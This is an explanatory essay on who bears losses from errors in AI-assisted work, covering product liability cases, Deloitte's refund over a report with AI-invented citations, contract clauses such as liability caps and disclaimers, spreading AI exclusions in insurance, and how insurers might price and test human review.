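American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide bring product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app. The judge allowed claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas or expression in its conversations. This distinction is much like the EU's exclusion of information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule.

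The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products across the United States and let people sue developers under federal law. Under existing law, American courts generally reject product liability claims for purely financial losses, so there too a taxpayer would usually have to sue the adviser.

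## Contracts and insurance: who bears the cost of a wrong report

When a wrong report costs a client only money, contracts and insurance largely determine who bears the loss. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded about A$98,000 of a A$440,000 fee because a report it wrote for the Australian government cited books that do not exist. Strict product liability would not have helped the government, because nobody was injured.

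### The report and the refund

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check whether a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients was working as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors a welfare academic had found in the report. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had alerted the media.

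The department later released its correspondence with Deloitte, which includes the journalist's list. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither exists. An article by Carolyn Adams seemed not to exist either. The report also cited a real article under the wrong title to support a point about software design, although the article is about the conditions attached to welfare payments. Tadros and Karp (2025) add in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the report contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

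Deloitte admitted in September that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had approved AI tools for a different job, analysing computer code. The department complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed citations without mentioning that AI was the cause.

Deloitte then corrected the references and rewrote the summary of the court case in a review overseen by its chief risk officer. The firm insisted that its findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since the main work was technical. But the department had paid for independent assurance, and invented sources give readers less reason to trust the rest of the report.

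The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, which was 22% of the fee, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid. The refund equalled the last instalment because the contract tied that payment to a final report of professional quality. A client that wants more leverage can make a larger share of the fee depend on the finished work.

Deloitte had a process for human review but did not use it. Its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter that the blog amediadragon (2025) reproduces from the *Australian Financial Review*, and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

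By December 2025 officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Losing that place was probably a bigger threat to the firm than the refund. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) lists large consultancy contracts active in the second half of 2025, and Deloitte's total at least A$26.7 million, more than 270 times the refund.

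### What the government changed

AGS, the government's legal service, records that optional model clauses on suppliers' use of AI came out on 17 March 2025, months before Deloitte delivered its report. After the scandal the government decided that consultants on its main supplier panels must disclose any planned use of AI when they quote for work. The Oberon Review reports that the government also planned a clause keeping consultants fully responsible for their services whether or not they use generative AI.

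The new templates let an agency forbid or consent to a consultant's use of AI, according to an email from the Department of Finance. If the agency consents, the consultant may use only the systems it has approved, and must check their output and keep detailed records. The law firm JWS (2025) objected to similar wording in the model clauses because it leaves out the buyer's role. If the agency supplies the data, the consultant may be unable to check its quality.

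Deloitte's unapproved use of AI on citations would clearly have breached these terms. But the email includes no maximum error rate or number of outputs the consultant must check, so a quick skim might count as a quality check.

A second case shows the limits of disclosure. Deloitte wrote a A$166,000 study for the state of Western Australia on merging three universities, and disclosed in it that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The study still contained invented references. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, also describes an appendix that gives the total of two costs as A$399 million when they add up to A$659 million. It isn't clear whether AI caused the wrong sum. The state was told that the errors did not affect the findings, but it asked for a refund in October 2026. In November it suspended Deloitte from government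 work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

The A$260 million gap in that appendix is more than 1,500 times the fee. If a client relied on such a figure and lost 1% of it, a full refund would cover about a sixteenth of the loss.

### The clauses that divide a loss

Two contracts usually matter, one between the client and the professional firm and one between the firm and its software vendor. Each can shift the loss from a wrong report in several ways.

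An output disclaimer, which warns the buyer not to rely on the work, makes much more sense for a rough draft than for advice that a client buys to make a decision. In Wellington, New Zealand, the mayor complained that AI had written "large chunks" of a NZ$435,000 Deloitte report on council staffing. The report counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by NZ$21.5 million. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, reports that Deloitte told readers in the fine print to validate the assumptions and not to base decisions on them, and that it had not offered a refund.

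An accuracy commitment protects the client less than it seems to. If a vendor promises that 99% of outputs will be correct, and the one wrong output in 100 costs the client $2 million, the vendor has still kept its promise. A client worried about one disastrous error needs a separate promise about that kind of error. The contract also has to specify how to measure accuracy. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, a random sample of 100 outputs will contain two or more errors about 26% of the time, so the parties could easily argue over whether a bad sample proves a breach.

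A human checkpoint requires a qualified person to approve the output before anyone acts on it. It can prevent errors, but it also shifts liability, because a vendor can refuse to pay if the customer skipped the check. An indemnity can make the vendor pay if a third party sues the customer. A liability cap often limits recovery to a year's fees, and the cap also applies to the indemnity unless the contract exempts it.

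Some liability caps come from legislation instead of negotiation. Deloitte's letters to the department carry a notice that a scheme under Australia's professional standards laws limits the firm's liability. These laws let members of a professional body cap the damages they owe, provided they have enough insurance or assets to pay up to the cap.

### Fees against control

Vendors argue that unlimited liability is out of proportion to their fees. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's guide to these negotiations, lists their reasons: outputs are probabilistic, customers may supply bad data or skip a review, and the loss may surface long after delivery.

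The strength of this argument depends on whether errors come one at a time. Suppose a vendor has 500 customers who each pay $60,000 a year, or $30 million in total. If one customer a year loses $2 million, full compensation would cost $4,000 per customer, which a price rise of about 7% would cover. But if one faulty update causes the same loss at 50 customers, the bill is $100 million, more than three years' revenue. Vendors therefore have a good reason to cap their total liability for a single fault, and a weaker one to cap each customer's claim at a year's fees.

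Customers reply that whoever controls the system should bear its risk. The vendor chose the model, can test it, and can fix it for everyone at once. If a programmer at the vendor had introduced a security hole, the vendor would be responsible for it, and customers think the same rule should apply when AI writes the code.

Morgan Lewis recommends separating the risk of producing the work from the risk of using it. A vendor that builds a financial model would be responsible if the model didn't meet the specification, and the customer would be responsible for entering wrong figures or acting on the model without the agreed sign-off. Liability for ordinary defects would stay under the general cap, and the first remedy would be to correct them. Risks such as data breaches could have a higher cap.

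This division is sensible, but a difficult case arises when a customer carries out the agreed review and still misses a subtle error that was already in the output. The vendor produced the error, so it should pay under the control principle, but the general cap would still apply.

### Who pays for a $2 million mistake

Suppose a consultancy uses AI to prepare a report and negligently misses a serious error that costs the client $2 million. The AI vendor's contract caps its liability at one year's fees, or $60,000, and the consultancy's insurance excludes claims involving AI. The consultancy pays the client $2 million, recovers $60,000 from the vendor, and bears the remaining $1.94 million.

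Two of these terms vary in the table. When insurance covers the claim, the consultancy pays the first $100,000 and the insurer keeps whatever the vendor pays.

| Consultancy's liability to the client | Its insurance | Client bears | Vendor bears | Insurer bears | Consultancy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Excludes AI | $0 | $60,000 | $0 | $1,940,000 |
| Unlimited | Covers AI | $0 | $60,000 | $1,840,000 | $100,000 |
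| Capped at $500,000 | Excludes AI | $1,500,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $440,000 |
| Capped at $500,000 | Covers AI | $1,500,000 | $60,000 | $340,000 | $100,000 |

The vendor bears 3% of the loss in every row, although it may be the only party able to fix the fault. In the first row, the client recovers its full loss only if the consultancy can pay $1.94 million. A small consultancy might go bankrupt, and the client would then bear most of the loss even though the contract promised full compensation.

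Insurance also reduces the consultancy's financial incentive to check its work. If a perfect review costs $2,000 and the firm would bear $1.94 million of the loss from an error, the review pays for itself whenever the chance of such an error exceeds about 0.1%. If the firm would bear only $100,000, the chance must exceed 2%. An insurer that covers AI errors therefore needs another way to make the firm check its work.

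### How insurers responded

Older insurance policies mostly didn't mention AI. The law firm Fenwick explains that they often covered it by implication, so a technology firm's policy for professional errors would cover a failure in any kind of software. Insurers call this silent cover, and they dislike it because they may be bearing a risk they never charged for.

Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them:

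| Form | What it removes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

None of these would usually matter to the consultancy in the example, because they modify general liability policies, which cover things like injuries and damaged buildings. A client's financial loss from bad advice falls under professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover.

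The insurer W. R. Berkley's exclusion is much more relevant, because it is meant for professional liability policies as well as directors' liability policies. It removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, not just the policyholder. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that it extends to a policyholder's failure to notice that a third party's material came from AI. A consultancy that banned AI could therefore have no cover for a claim arising from a subcontractor's use of a chatbot.

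The Verisk forms and Berkley's exclusion use the phrase "arising out of". Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that courts read this phrase broadly, so even a loose causal link to AI might be enough to exclude a claim. Suppose a consultancy discloses that it used AI to proofread a report, and the client sues over a wrong sum that a person typed. The insurer could argue that the claim arose partly from AI proofreading that missed the mistake, and use the disclosure as evidence. That would be unfortunate, because governments are trying to encourage disclosure.

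Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the work was done. So if a firm's insurer adds an AI exclusion at the 2027 renewal, the firm may lose cover for AI-assisted reports it wrote in 2025, when its policy had no such exclusion.

It is hard to tell how many firms these exclusions affect. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's forms immediately, but his company sells the replacement cover. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, still didn't know how many insurers were using them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites data showing 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. According to Rough Notes, other insurers that have drafted restrictions include AIG, Chubb, Great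 American and QBE. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies too. Many policies still don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this could lead to disputed claims.

No leading court case has yet tested the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to quickly add some version of them to most kinds of policy. But she thinks competition may deter some insurers, because a policy that excludes AI is worth little to a business that uses AI everywhere. She expects some to charge extra for the risk instead. Lam defends exclusions by arguing that insurers who couldn't exclude a new risk might refuse to insure the business at all.

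### Policies that cover AI errors

A few insurers sell the missing cover separately. Testudo, which planned to launch at the end of 2025 with backing from the Lloyd's of London market, designed its policy to cover financial loss that a third party suffers because of negligent errors in AI output, as in the $2 million example. The policy also covers defamation, copyright claims, injuries, property damage and leaked data. Testudo decided not to insure companies that build or customise AI models for sale, so the policy suits the consultancy but not its vendor.

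National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that Armilla, another start-up working with Lloyd's, and the large reinsurer Munich Re also sell dedicated AI cover. Doctronic's malpractice policy is a medical example.

A firm with two policies should compare their wording closely. If the main policy excludes anything "arising out of" AI and the new one covers only errors "arising from AI outputs", a claim about poor supervision of staff who used AI might not be covered by either.

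### Setting a price without a claims history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there are few to work from. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found nearly 11 times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. But the largest groups in the study concern patents, copyright and privacy, so they are little help in pricing the risk of bad advice.

Testing can supply part of the answer. Suppose a consultancy issues 500 AI-assisted reports a year, and an insurer has experts check 300 finished ones and finds serious errors in three. If one serious error in 50 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is:

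500 × 1% × 2% × $500,000 = $50,000 a year

The sample is small, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the cost between $10,000 and $145,000. How often clients notice errors and sue is harder to estimate, because testing reports can't measure it. If that share could be anything from one in 200 to one in 20, the cost range widens to between about $2,600 and $360,000. More testing would give a better estimate of the error rate, but only years of claims data can show how often errors lead to lawsuits.

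Shared software also makes claims harder to predict. An insurer with 1,000 such clients would expect about 100 claims a year, and if the claims were independent, the total would nearly always fall between 80 and 120. If most of the clients use the same model, one fault could produce several hundred claims at once. An insurer can protect itself by capping its total payout for a single fault or by refusing some clients who depend on a model that many of its existing clients use.

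Insurers differ in how much they inspect. Testudo promised not to carry out "invasive, time-consuming audits", and offers brokers reports on a client's AI exposure and monitoring of AI lawsuits. Skipping audits keeps the policy easy to buy, but lawsuits elsewhere are little evidence of whether this client's reports are right. By contrast, the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Monitoring could produce the error data that insurers lack, but it can only block the errors it detects.

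Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to sell such evidence to insurers, argues that insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports her figure that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest, but the figure is plausible because controls such as password policies do not stop a model from inventing a court case.

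### Does insurance reward checking or paperwork?

The British law firm DWF's *The future is now* (2025) lists ten points that professional firms and their insurers should consider. They include who is accountable for the AI, how the firm vetted the supplier, what training staff receive, and what the firm tells clients. One point covers tests and audits of the AI system, but none covers the share of errors that the firm's reviewers catch, although DWF considers it essential that a person checks every output.

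A firm can answer all ten points well and still have reviewers who approve reports without reading them. Suppose the consultancy's 500 draft reports contain 25 serious errors. Careful reviewers catch 20, leaving the five in the earlier calculation and an expected claims cost of $50,000. Reviewers who merely sign leave all 25, and the expected cost is $250,000. Careful review costs $300 a report, or $150,000 a year, which is less than the $200,000 it saves in expected claims. But if the insurer sees only signatures, it will charge a careful firm the same premium as a careless one, and the careful firm will be $150,000 a year worse off, less what it saves on the share of each claim it pays itself.

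An insurer relying on past claims would be slow to identify the careless firm. The firm would average one claim every two years, so it would have a 22% chance of going three years without one. The insurer would do better to plant known errors in some drafts, with the firm's consent, and base the premium on how many the reviewers find. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, but the test would at least distinguish reviewers who read the reports from those who don't.

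An absolute exclusion such as Berkley's denies cover both to firms that check AI output and to firms that don't, because it depends on whether anyone used AI. The firm bears the whole loss, which gives it a strong reason to check if it knows about the exclusion and has enough money to lose.

If only the signature counts, the reviewer's main function may be to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it.

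Vendors' statements can encourage this. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells the legal research tool CoCounsel, writes that accountability for AI-assisted work "remains entirely human". The company also promises traceable sources and reasoning that a professional can verify, which would give reviewers some real control. But it holds the professional responsible for the outcome, even if the error began in the software.

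Elish's argument doesn't excuse every reviewer. It is fair to hold Deloitte responsible, because the firm chose to use AI on the citations and anyone there could have looked up Crawford's books in a few minutes. The argument applies much better to an employee who must approve 200 outputs a day without seeing the underlying data. That employee's signature is very weak evidence that the work is good, but they could lose their job over it, and the vendor could use it to argue that the customer had accepted the output.

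Contracts could prevent some of this by setting conditions for human review. A clause could state how long the reviewer has for each output, which sources they must be able to open, and that they may reject the work without being penalized for missing the deadline. If the vendor or the employer doesn't provide those conditions, the reviewer's approval should not shift the loss from that party to anyone else.
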